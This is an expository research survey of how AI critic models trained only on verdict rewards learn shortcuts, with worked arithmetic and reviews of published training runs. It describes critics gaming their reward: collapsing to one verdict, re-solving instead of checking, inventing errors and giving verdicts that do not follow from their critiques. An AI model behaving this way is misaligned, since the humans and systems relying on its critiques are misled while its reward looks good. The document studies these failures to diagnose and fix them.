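# Shortcuts learned by AI critics that are rewarded only for the right verdict

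## How critics are trained on outcome labels

A critic is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique and ends with a verdict. The verdict can be a word ("correct" or "incorrect"), a score, or the number of the first wrong step. Some papers call the critic a verifier or a judge. The model that wrote the solution is the solver, which some papers call the generator, the actor or the policy. Much of the work on critics concerns mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with a known one.

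Take an invented example. A school buys 8 boxes of 15 pencils and 6 boxes of 12 pens, then hands out 40 items. How many items are left? A solver writes four steps:

1. Pencils: 8 × 15 = 120.
2. Pens: 6 × 12 = 62.
3. Together: 120 + 62 = 182.
4. After handing out 40: 182 − 40 = 142.

Step 2 is wrong because 6 × 12 is 72, and the right final answer is 152. Steps 3 and 4 only carry the wrong number forward. A good critique would approve step 1, correct the multiplication in step 2, and end with the verdict "incorrect, first error in step 2".

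Developers train critics partly to help people check work. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that human feedback will become too expensive and too difficult to collect as models improve, and proposes using critics to keep supervising them. An earlier model, CriticGPT, had the more modest purpose of assisting human labellers. Critics also help to choose among solutions. In *Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a solver writes many solutions to one problem, those in which the critic finds an error are discarded, and a majority vote among the rest decides the answer. The solver can also use the critique to revise its work.

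A critic can also supply the reward for training a solver. *RL Tango* (2025) describes a method that alternates between training a solver and training a critic. For a solution with K steps, the solver receives a reward of 1/K for each step the critic approves and −1/K for each step it does not. A careless critique probably does the most harm in this role, because the critic's judgement of each step is used directly to train another model.

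Developers need solutions of known quality to train a critic. People can provide step labels, which mark each step of a solution as sound or unsound, but this is slow. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark with human step labels for recent open-ended mathematics problems, took over 500 hours to annotate, and a training set is usually much larger than a benchmark. Outcome labels take almost no work by comparison, because a program can mark a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer and incorrect otherwise. The pencil solution's outcome label is "incorrect" because its final answer is 142 and the reference answer is 152.

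That label does not show where the mistake is, and an outcome label can also be wrong about the reasoning. If the solver had made a second mistake in step 4 and written 182 − 40 = 152, the label would have been "correct" despite the two errors. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges such false positives but says that earlier researchers still trained good scoring models on outcome labels.

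### The training loop

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both solver and critic in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. The model first writes several solutions to each problem, and a program labels each solution by its final answer. Each training case is a triplet (x, y, c) of the problem x, the solution y and the label c, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one.

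Chen and colleagues then discard malformed and overlong solutions, drop every problem the solver never answered correctly, and fill each batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The balance matters because a critic that reads mostly wrong solutions can end up judging every solution incorrect, as *RL Tango* reports.

The critic then reads the problem and the solution, without the reference answer, and writes several critiques of that same solution. Each ends in a verdict v, and each earns a reward:

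$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is a verdict reward, which depends only on whether the verdict agrees with the label. *RL Tango* adds a format term, which shrinks when, for instance, the critic leaves out the justification of a step or numbers the steps differently from the solution. Such a format check ensures that the critic writes something about each step, but not that what it writes is true.

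The outcome label can even give a careful critic less reward than a careless one. The version of the pencil solution with two slips still reaches the right answer, so a critic that catches both slips and answers "incorrect" earns 0, while a critic that misses both and answers "correct" earns 1.

The last stage turns rewards into a change in the model. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and then compares the actual reward with the prediction. (Reinforcement learning researchers call that second network a critic as well, which is unfortunate; it has nothing to do with critiques.) GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the standard of comparison. The advantage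 of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output i, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms in the objective hold the process back: one limits how much the model gains from a large change in the probability of any token, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

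Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the pencil solution. The first catches the mistake in 6 × 12. The second ignores the steps, works out 152 on its own and notes that 142 is a different number. The third complains that 8 × 15 is 110, which is false, and passes over step 2. All three end in "incorrect". The fourth approves every step and ends in "correct". The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.433, so the advantages are

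$$\frac{1 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx 0.58 \ \text{(three times)}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.75}{0.433} \approx -1.73$$

(This follows Chen and colleagues in dividing by G inside the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 would give 0.5 and −1.5; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

So training rewards the critique that made up an error as much as the one that found the real error. When each output gets a single reward at its end, GRPO also gives every token in that output the same advantage. The tokens in the false sentence about 8 × 15 therefore get the same advantage as those in the verdict that follows it.

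If all four verdicts had agreed, all four rewards would have been equal and every advantage zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *VeriGate* (2026) addresses one such case, in which every output in the group earns 0 and the reward contributes no gradient. The same happens when every output earns 1, so a group of four right verdicts provides no training signal about which of the four critiques were good.

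### Step labels from sampled continuations

The obvious remedy is to label steps instead of whole solutions, and there is a way to do that without people. Wang and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step and have a model, the completer, finish it N times. The soft label of the step is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of continuations that end in the reference answer}}{N}$$

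The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 if none does. In the pencil example, seven of eight continuations from step 1 might reach 152, which gives a soft label of 7/8 and a hard label of 1. Continuations from step 2 start with the figure of 62 pens already written, so most will end in 142.

Later projects refine the rule. When a solution's final answer is wrong, Yang and colleagues label a step as the first error only if every continuation from that step and from each later step fails, while more than half of those from each earlier step succeed. They discard the solution if no step fits. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also try labels based on the change in the success rate, reasoning that a step that raises it from 10% to 50% is different from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They then train a critic to write out its reasoning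 about a single step and judge it. The reward is 1 if the judgement matches the label and 0 if not, so it still depends only on the verdict, but for one step instead of the whole solution.

These labels also depend on final answers, because the program checks only whether a continuation ends in the reference answer. Suppose one continuation in eight recalculates 6 × 12 after step 2 and reaches the reference answer, 152. The soft label is then 1/8, and the hard label marks "6 × 12 = 62" as a good step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) aims to correct such overestimates. The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where a weak completer can fail every time it continues from a correct step.

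Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace the problem to confusing whether a step is correct now with how likely success is later. *SCAN* (2025) makes the narrower claim that a model trained on such labels estimates only the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from that point. This seems right, and it means that switching to a stronger completer can change a step's label even if the step itself stays the same.

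### ProcessBench and its score

Researchers need step labels made by people to test whether a critic can locate mistakes. The standard test, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from four existing collections. GSM8K has grade-school problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to competition or olympiad level. The critic must output the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. Counting starts at 0, so the right output for the pencil solution would be 1.

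The test requires only the first error to be identified because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. For example, step 3 of the pencil solution adds 120 and 62 correctly, but reasonable people could disagree about whether that makes the step correct.

Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth where needed until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. An outcome label can mark a solution correct even when its steps contain an error. By the annotators' labels, this is true of 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a right final answer and 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

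The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of erroneous solutions on which the critic names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions on which it reports no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

(Elsewhere F1 usually combines precision and recall. Here it does not.) Zheng and colleagues chose it to balance two failings, finding fault too readily and missing errors. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers: a critic with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 scores 0.45, where the ordinary average would be 0.60. A critic that always says "no error" has a = 0 and b = 1, and scores

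$$\frac{2 \times 0 \times 1}{0 + 1} = 0$$

A critic that accepts every solution scores 0, although its accuracy is about 35%, since 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions are sound. A critic that finds an error in every solution has b = 0 and also scores 0.

Researchers still use the score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applies it to a model that gives each step a probability instead of writing a critique, and takes the first step below 0.5 as the reported error. ProcessBench can score such a model because it checks only the index of the reported step. A critic that names step 2 of the pencil solution on the grounds that pens come in boxes of ten gets the same credit as one that did the multiplication.

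### Four faults that a right verdict can hide

Neither the verdict reward nor the ProcessBench score depends on the text of the critique, so a critic can do well on both while writing poor critiques. Four faults matter most. A critic with any of them can still receive the full reward of 1 on the pencil solution, though its average reward depends on the mix of labels in the training data.

In *solve-and-compare*, the critic solves the whole problem itself and bases its verdict on whether its final answer matches the solution's. For example, it gets 152, sees that the solution's answer is 142, and answers "incorrect" without judging any of the solution's four steps.

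In *single-verdict collapse*, a critic gives the same verdict to nearly every solution. It answers "incorrect" here, and would have done so even if step 2 had read 72 and the later steps had followed from it.

An *invented error* is a flaw that the critique reports but the solution does not contain, such as the complaint that 8 × 15 is 110.

A *decoupled verdict* is one that does not follow from the critique before it. For example, the critic might approve all four steps and then answer "incorrect". It might also spot the 62 and still answer "correct", which receives no reward in this case.

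One critique can show more than one of these faults. For example, a critic that has worked out the answer 152 itself but must still name a flaw in the solution may just pick step 1.

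## Calculations of what the verdict reward pays for

The verdict reward depends only on the verdict and the label, so the average reward for a critic that follows a simple rule is easy to calculate. Some rules that involve no checking yield as much reward as honest checking, or more. The numbers below are illustrative, except where a named study measured them.

### One verdict for everything

Suppose 80% of the solutions in a training set are wrong. A critic that always answers "incorrect" agrees with the label 80% of the time and earns an average of 0.8. An honest critic that is right about 70% of the wrong solutions and 70% of the right ones earns

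$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.7$$

so the critic that reads nothing does better. On balanced data the blanket verdict earns only 0.5, while the honest critic still earns 0.7.

If a share p of the solutions are correct, rejecting everything earns 1 − p. This beats a critic that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect solutions whenever 1 − p is higher than the critic's accuracy. A critic that is right 90% of the time therefore gains from the shortcut only if more than 90% of the solutions are wrong. A weaker critic gains from it at a lower share of wrong solutions, and critics tend to be weak at the start of training.

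Imbalance also distorts the verdicts of a critic that does check. Out of 100 solutions in the first example, the honest critic finds no error in 14 of the 20 right ones and in 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Because 24 of these 38 solutions are wrong, the critic would get more reward by giving a decoupled verdict, which means approving every step of all 38 and then answering "incorrect".

Having equal numbers of right and wrong solutions doesn't remove every shortcut of this kind. Suppose half the solutions in a set are for easy problems and 80% of those are right, while the other half are for hard problems and 20% of those are right. Half of all the solutions are right, but a critic that reads only the problem still earns 0.8 on average if it answers "correct" when the problem looks easy and "incorrect" when it looks hard.

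A critic that grades on a scale can also collect reward by giving every answer the middle grade. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to grade proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its grade and an expert's. Always answering 0.5 earns at least 0.5 on every proof. If the three grades were equally common, it would earn 0.67 on average, compared with 0.5 for always answering 0 or always answering 1.

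### Solving the problem again

Now take a critic that solves each problem itself and compares final answers. Let a be the share of problems it solves correctly, and p again the share of solutions that are correct. Let c be the chance that a wrong critic and a wrong solution arrive at the same answer (this c has nothing to do with the label c in the training triplet). If the critic's mistakes are independent of the solver's, there are five cases:

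| Critic's answer | Solution's answer | Verdict | Earns the reward? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | correct | yes | ap |
| right | wrong | incorrect | yes | a(1 − p) |
| wrong | right | incorrect | no | (1 − a)p |
| wrong | wrong, but different | incorrect | yes | (1 − a)(1 − p)(1 − c) |
| wrong | wrong in the same way | correct | no | (1 − a)(1 − p)c |

Adding up the rows that earn the reward gives

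$$\text{verdict accuracy} = a + (1 - a)(1 - p)(1 - c)$$

With a = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the critic's average reward is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94. It gets this without reading any steps, and reading them could add at most 0.06.

The independence assumption is doubtful, especially when one model plays both roles. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. But for a strong critic, dependence matters less than one might expect. Whenever the critic's own answer is right, its verdict is right too, whatever the solver did, so its accuracy cannot fall below a. Suppose that a = 0.9 and that, on the problems the critic gets wrong, 90% of the solutions are also wrong and 60% of those give the same wrong answer as the critic. The critic's verdict accuracy is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.936, almost the same as before.

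This critic does poorly on solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. It objects to them only when its own answer is wrong, which happens 10% of the time, and even then the flawed step is not the reason. The outcome label marks these solutions as correct, so the reward does not discourage the critic from accepting them.

The reward can be higher for re-solving than for perfect checking. A critic that finds every flaw and answers "incorrect" whenever there is one will disagree with the label on every right-answer solution that contains a flaw. If these make up a share f of the right-answer solutions, the critic earns 1 − pf. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a large model as judge and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the right answers from three open models. With f = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the perfect checker earns 0.85, compared with 0.94 for re-solving.

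The size of this effect depends on the problems. By the human labels in ProcessBench, such flaws are much rarer on grade-school problems than on Omni-MATH, so on a balanced set the perfect checker would earn about 0.98 on the former and 0.74 on the latter. (A critic would also solve fewer of the Omni-MATH problems, so the 0.94 would not carry over unchanged.)

Whether re-solving is a fault depends partly on what the critic is asked to do. *Critique to Verify* (2025) prompts the critic for a step-by-step analysis and then for "True" if the final answer is correct. Re-solving is a legitimate way to reach the verdict, but it weakens the analysis, because a critic that has only computed the correct answer, 152, can't explain what went wrong in a solution that gives 142.

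The formula also shows that high verdict accuracy is weak evidence of checking. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), which tests models on inferences from clinical statements, reports that verdict accuracy often exceeds 70% even where solver accuracy is below 50%. It concludes that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning. This may be true, but a critic with a = 0.5, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2 would reach 70% just by re-solving the problem. A task with only a few possible answers would have a higher c, and at c = 0.5 the figure is about 63%. Where the solver is right only 30% of the time, a critic that rejects every solution also reaches 70%.

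### True and false critiques with the same verdict

Invented errors need no new calculation because, as with the pencil solution, the direct training signal never rewards a true critique more than a false one that ends in the same verdict. Shao and colleagues note that under their own reward, a critic can earn full marks on a flawed proof while reporting issues that do not exist.

The same holds for decoupled verdicts. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example from a model that was not trained as a critic. The correct answer to a counting problem is 48, and the solution gives 54. In its critique, the model first calls 54 a mistake, then calculates 54 itself and concludes that the solution is correct, but its verdict is "incorrect". Because that verdict is right, a verdict reward would give the critique a 1 and make the whole text more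 likely.

This is a bigger problem for critics than for solvers, whose reward also ignores the reasoning, mainly because critics are more likely to be right by chance. A critic that picks its verdict by coin toss is right half the time, while a solver that guesses at the pencil problem has many numbers to choose from and will rarely hit 152.

Suppose 60 out of 100 critiques are sound and reach the right verdict, and the other 40 are unsound and reach it half the time. Then 80 critiques earn the reward, and 20 of them, or 25%, are unsound. If unsound reasoning reached the right result only 1% of the time, as it might when the answer is a number, less than 1% of the rewarded outputs would be unsound.

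Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument about models that choose the better of two responses in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. When a model's verdict matched the human preference, they judged its critique flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. By contrast, they found that right answers to mathematics problems very rarely came with invalid reasoning. The critique figures are probably somewhat too high because they depend on similarity to a human critique, so a valid objection that the human did not raise can count as a flaw.

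The contrast with mathematics also seems overstated given the 20–40% that Ding and colleagues found. The two groups used different problems and judge models, which may explain some of the gap. Flawed solutions are also rarely random guesses. A solver can skip a necessary argument, or make an assumption that happens to hold, and still have a good chance of reaching the right number. A large answer space therefore protects less well against nearly correct reasoning than against blind guessing.

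A critic is less likely to succeed by luck if it must also say where the error is. Ding and colleagues note that a critic asked a yes/no question can often guess the label without finding the error, so they add a penalty for pointing to the wrong place. The penalty is the distance between the step named and the true first error, divided by the number of steps in the solution. A right verdict on a flawed solution earns 1 point minus this penalty. In the four-step version of the pencil solution that reaches 152 through two mistakes, the first error is in step 2, so a critic that invents an error in step 1 loses a quarter of a point, while one that names step 2 but gives a false reason loses nothing.

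### When every output in the group agrees

With balanced data, honest checking should earn more reward than always giving the same verdict. But a critic that has already collapsed to one verdict may be unable to benefit from this because of the way GRPO uses rewards.

If the critic answers "incorrect" every time, all G outputs earn 1 on a wrong solution and 0 on a right one. Either way every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the model. The critic averages 0.5 on balanced data where an honest critic would average 0.7, but GRPO doesn't use that difference because it compares outputs only with other outputs for the same solution.

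Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, give the probability of such a group. If each output independently earns the reward with probability v, all G rewards are equal with probability

$$v^G + (1 - v)^G$$

A group provides no training signal when all its verdicts on a problem match, because they all earn the same reward. In groups of eight, this happens less than 1% of the time for a critic that is equally likely to give either verdict, and about 92% of the time for one that answers "correct" only 1% of the time. Groups without a signal are common in practice. Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four from a solver being trained on grade-school mathematics, and 69% provided no signal.

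In a nearly collapsed critic, by contrast, the rare dissenting outputs have a large effect. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how a lone wrong output in a group of right ones receives a very large negative advantage. In a group of eight, one "correct" among seven "incorrect" verdicts gets an advantage of about +2.65 if the solution is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. If dissent is unrelated to the quality of the solution and 80% of the solutions are wrong, four out of five of these large adjustments discourage dissent, and the critic moves closer to complete collapse. On balanced data, half of them encourage dissent, and these occur on the right solutions, so the critic could slowly learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

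"Cannot leave" should therefore mean only that the verdict reward doesn't push the critic to leave, though other parts of training might. If the reference copy in GRPO's drift penalty still gives varied verdicts, the penalty pulls the critic back towards them. This pull may be weak, since Wang and colleagues give the term a weight of 0.001. If the same model also trains as a solver, those updates change the critic too.

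Several remedies restore a signal, but not all of them would help a collapsed critic. DAPO, one of the methods that *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews, resamples groups whose rewards are all equal. This works if the model sometimes behaves differently, but a fully collapsed critic would give the same verdict again. Using larger groups has the same limitation.

Replacing the group average with a fixed standard is more promising. Nie and colleagues use an advantage of 2r − 1, which is +1 for every rewarded output and −1 for every other one. With groups of four, their solver scored 73.8% on the test problems under this rule and 28.4% with the usual group average. With groups of eight, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%. Under the same rule, each "incorrect" that a collapsed critic gives to a right solution would have an advantage of −1, which at least makes that verdict less likely.

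*EmoGavel* (2026) uses another remedy for judgements with two options. When every output in a group is wrong, it adds the true label to the group with a positive advantage. For a critic that rejects everything, these would be the groups for correct solutions. Either remedy could correct the verdict without improving the critique, since neither provides any information about the reasons for the verdict.

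### Whether training finds the shortcuts

A reward can permit a shortcut that training never finds. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this for solvers whose automatic checker sometimes accepts a wrong response, and their analysis carries over to critics fairly directly. Divide a critic's outputs into right verdicts with a sound critique (S), right verdicts with an unsound critique (U), and wrong verdicts (W). The expected reward is the total probability of S and U, however it divides between them. Let q be the share of U among the right verdicts. In their idealised model of training, q grows if and only if

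$$(\bar{s}_U - \bar{s}_S) \cdot (\bar{s}_S - \bar{s}_W) + q \, \lVert \bar{s}_U - \bar{s}_S \rVert^2 > 0$$

where each $\bar{s}$ is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that kind of output more likely. The second term is never negative and grows with q, because training reinforces whatever already earns reward. The first term depends on whether the changes that make sound critiques more likely than wrong verdicts also favour unsound critiques over sound ones.

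In the simplest case, with three possible outputs and a separate parameter for each, the terms come to −1 and 2q. The unsound share then grows only if it is already above one half, so a critic that starts with mostly sound reasons would become sounder, even though the reward doesn't depend on those reasons. A language model's outputs share parameters, so its threshold could be anywhere, but the starting point probably matters a great deal.

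Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more optimistic. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right result, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and s the share of outputs with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantage of sound reasoning approaches

$$\frac{(1 - s)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

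where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β and the rewards vary at all, GRPO favours sound reasoning on average without ever looking at it.

This calculation is for solvers, and the effect is weaker for critics that give a two-way verdict. With s = 0.5 and α = 0.95, sound reasoning has an average advantage of 0.90 if the solver's unsound reasoning succeeds 5% of the time. The advantage falls to about 0.50 for a critic whose unsound critiques reach the right verdict half the time. That still favours sound critiques substantially, and is probably the best reason to doubt that invented errors must spread.

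The push disappears when the shortcut is accurate. A critic that re-solves the problem with a = 0.9 and c = 0.2 gives the right verdict on 98% of wrong solutions, so β may be higher than α. When a flawed solution has the right answer, a sound critique ends in "incorrect" and gets no reward, so α is near zero. After a complete collapse, σ is zero, so the theorem does not apply.

Unsound reasoning can have a negative advantage on average even when the unsound reasoning that reaches the right result has a positive one. This may be why Ding and colleagues saw a solver's accuracy rise during training while the share of its right answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

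Re-solving stops being worthwhile when the problems are too hard for the critic. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, a critic that re-solves must solve half the problems to match the honest critic's reward of 0.7. If it solves only 10%, its reward is 0.46, which is less than it would get by tossing a coin. Such a critic may still notice that 6 × 12 is not 62. Careful checking could then be the easiest way to reach the right verdict, so solve-and-compare should be most common on problems that the critic finds easy.

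The calculations predict different observations. A collapse caused by imbalance should be visible in the training logs as the same verdict on nearly every solution, close to zero accuracy on the less common class, and an average reward that settles at the share of the more common label. The best confirmation would be if otherwise identical runs used different mixes of right and wrong solutions and only the unbalanced ones collapsed. To test the zero-gradient argument, a researcher could move a collapsed critic to balanced data and see whether it stays collapsed when rewards are compared with the group average but recovers when they are compared with a fixed standard.

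The critical test for solve-and-compare uses flawed solutions with right answers, such as those that Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. A critic that only re-solves the problem and compares answers should object to these solutions about as often as it gets the problem wrong itself, and on the same problems, however obvious the flaw. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a correlation between solving and verifying ability. That fits the formula but doesn't show that critics use this shortcut, because a critic that is better at math should also be better at checking steps.

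Invented errors are harder to detect. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, since the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Someone has to check the critiques against the solutions. It would be worrying if verdict accuracy rose during training while the share of reported flaws that really exist stayed flat or fell. If both rose, that would support Wen and colleagues. To detect decoupled verdicts, a reader could look at each critique with its verdict removed and judge which verdict it supports. Training on verdicts alone is predicted to leave many critiques that don't match their verdicts, even when the verdicts are right.

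## Training runs that collapsed to a single verdict

Developers who report single-verdict collapse mostly mention it as a problem they had to fix to get the result they wanted. *RL Tango* and *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, an unreviewed report by the cloud company Nebius, both describe a critic that came to reject everything. Xiong and colleagues saw a drift towards approval instead. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, by Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), the critic approved nearly everything before any reinforcement learning, and a verdict reward made it less one-sided.

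| Critic | Model | What it judges | Class balance | Favoured verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Qwen2.5-7B | solutions to maths problems | mostly wrong at first | "incorrect", always | class weights |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | single steps of maths solutions | 56.5% or 70.2% positive, depending on the labelling rule (1.5B) | approval, mostly | equal numbers of each label |
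| Nebius | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | patches by software agents | "significantly more" wrong | "BAD", always | equal numbers of each label |
| Xu and colleagues | DS-Qwen-1.5B | its own maths solutions | 27% wrong | approval, mostly | verdict reward |

In the first three cases, the critic moved towards whichever label was more common. The Nebius case is especially strong evidence of this because the same model was too lenient when prompted before training, and training on mostly bad patches completely reversed that tendency.

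### *RL Tango*: a critic that rejected everything

The critic in *RL Tango* started as a plain base model, weaker at mathematics than the solver. It trained alone for 40 steps before it began to guide the solver, then received one update for every three of the solver's. The solver was weakest early on, so most of the solutions the critic read then were wrong. With the ordinary GRPO advantage, the critic soon judged every solution incorrect. The paper calls this state "trivial but locally stable", but doesn't report what share of the solutions were wrong or how many steps the collapse took.

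The remedy multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on whether the solution was right or wrong. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions, the weights are

$$s_+ \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_+}}, \qquad s_- \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_-}}$$

The counts are moving averages over recent batches, with a decay factor of 0.8, so one unusual batch cannot change the weights much. The weights adjust automatically as the solver improves and right answers become more common.

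For example, a critic might judge five solutions, four wrong and one right. If it rejects two of the wrong ones and approves the rest, its rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. With four wrong solutions to one right, wrong solutions get half the weight of right ones, here 0.5 and 1.

| Solution | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Weighted advantage | Direction of the push |
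|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | incorrect | 1 | +0.82 | +0.41 | rejection |
| wrong | incorrect | 1 | +0.82 | +0.41 | rejection |
| wrong | correct | 0 | −1.22 | −0.61 | rejection |
| wrong | correct | 0 | −1.22 | −0.61 | rejection |
| right | correct | 1 | +0.82 | +0.82 | approval |

A negative advantage on "correct" counts as a push towards rejection because it makes "correct" less likely. Adding up the pushes is a simplification, since it treats the critic as having one general tendency to reject, while training also changes how it responds to particular solutions. Without weights, the pushes towards rejection total 4.08 and the push towards approval is 0.82, a ratio of 5 to 1. With weights, the ratio falls to 2.5 to 1, which still favours rejection. Dividing by the full count instead of its square root would have lowered the ratio to 1.25 to 1, but might have let a handful of right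 solutions dominate each update.

It is unclear whether a group like this can occur. The formula gives each critique its own weight, which suggests that a group can contain critiques of different solutions. But the pseudocode in the appendix samples several critiques of a single solution, so the whole group shares one weight. If the critic gave the same mix of verdicts in every group, four such groups on wrong solutions and one on a right solution would favor rejection by 4 to 1 without the weights and 2 to 1 with them.

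The two versions differ much more once the critic has collapsed. If it gives five identical verdicts on one solution, every advantage is zero whatever the weights, so the weights cannot undo a collapse, though they can prevent one. In a mixed group of four wrong solutions and one right one, a critic that rejects everything earns 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.5 for each wrong solution and −2 for the right one, so the pushes for and against rejection cancel. Halving the four positive advantages leaves a net push away from rejection, and the critic could recover.

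With the weights in place, the critic's F1 score for final verdicts rose during training, and the finished critic averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, where a constant verdict scores 0. It is hard to say how much the weights contributed, because the paper's ablations only freeze the solver, freeze the critic or leave the critic out, and never remove the weights. The solver was also improving, which alone would have made the labels less lopsided.

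### *STEPWISER*: a drift towards approval

Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence on the cause, because they trained critics with and without balancing. They labelled steps by three rules. The absolute rule is the hard label described earlier, using sixteen continuations. The ratio rule marks a step positive if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, is above a threshold. The third rule combines the success rate with a term for progress.

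The absolute rule is lenient, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it marked 70.2% of steps positive. In early experiments the critic could score well by approving most of what it read, so Xiong and colleagues discarded positive examples until the two labels were equally common. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter critic without this balancing for comparison. The table gives plain averages over the four parts of ProcessBench, and the score is the average of the four harmonic means.

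| Labels | Training data | First error located | Sound solutions accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | balanced | 55% | 53% | 53.8 |
| Absolute | unbalanced | 28% | 69% | 40.0 |
| Ratio | balanced | 59% | 63% | 60.5 |
| Ratio | unbalanced | 36% | 73% | 47.9 |
| Progress | balanced | 64% | 60% | 61.9 |
| Progress | unbalanced | 38% | 70% | 49.4 |

Under all three rules, the critic trained on unbalanced data accepted more sound solutions and located far fewer errors. It drifted strongly towards approval but stayed well short of a constant verdict, since it still located over a quarter of the errors. Xiong and colleagues write that the bias grows during online training and eventually leads to instability and collapse.

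The paper's example of the imbalance, 56.5% positive labels, comes from the 1.5B model, which had a ratio threshold of 0.8. The 12.6-point loss was in the 7B model, which had a threshold of 0.7. For the same success rates, a lower threshold can only turn negative labels into positive ones, so the imbalance behind the loss was probably larger than 56.5%, though the paper does not give the share. An imbalance of only 56.5% would be a remarkably small cause for a loss of that size.

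Even a share of 56.5% could do considerable damage. Suppose a critic cannot tell a certain set of steps apart, and 56.5% of them have positive labels. Approving all of them earns 0.565 on average. Approving a random 56.5% of them earns

$$0.565^2 + 0.435^2 \approx 0.51$$

so the reward favours approving every one. A slight majority among the steps that the critic finds hard is enough to decide its verdict on all of them. The size of the majority affects how fast training gets there, and 800 training steps leave plenty of time. On balanced data, there is no such majority overall, although there can still be one among the hard steps.

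Besides drifting toward approval, the critic seems to have become worse at telling good steps from bad on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the critic trained on unbalanced ratio labels located 29.4% of the first errors instead of 49.4%, yet it accepted no more of the sound solutions (49.6%, against 50.2%). The other two rules show the same pattern. If the critic had only started approving more often, it should have accepted more sound solutions as well. Perhaps easy approvals earned so much of the reward that training did little to teach it anything subtler.

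The losses are also surprisingly similar, at 13.8 points for the absolute labels, 12.6 for the ratio labels and 12.5 for the progress labels. With the 1.5B model, the absolute labels were far more imbalanced than the ratio labels. If the same was true for the 7B model, the absolute labels should have led to a clearly larger loss than the ratio labels, but the difference was only 1.2 points.

Balancing may also have helped by changing the mix of problems. Problems that are easy for the solver presumably contribute most of the positive steps, so discarding positives leaves a larger share of hard problems in the training set. Xiong and colleagues suspect that such a shift explains why their critic had only a small lead over a plain classifier on held-out steps with absolute labels. The loss of data probably mattered less. The 1.5B model's solutions contained about 3.5 million steps, of which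 around two million would remain after balancing the absolute labels, and a run of 800 updates with 1,024 prompts each needs about 820,000.

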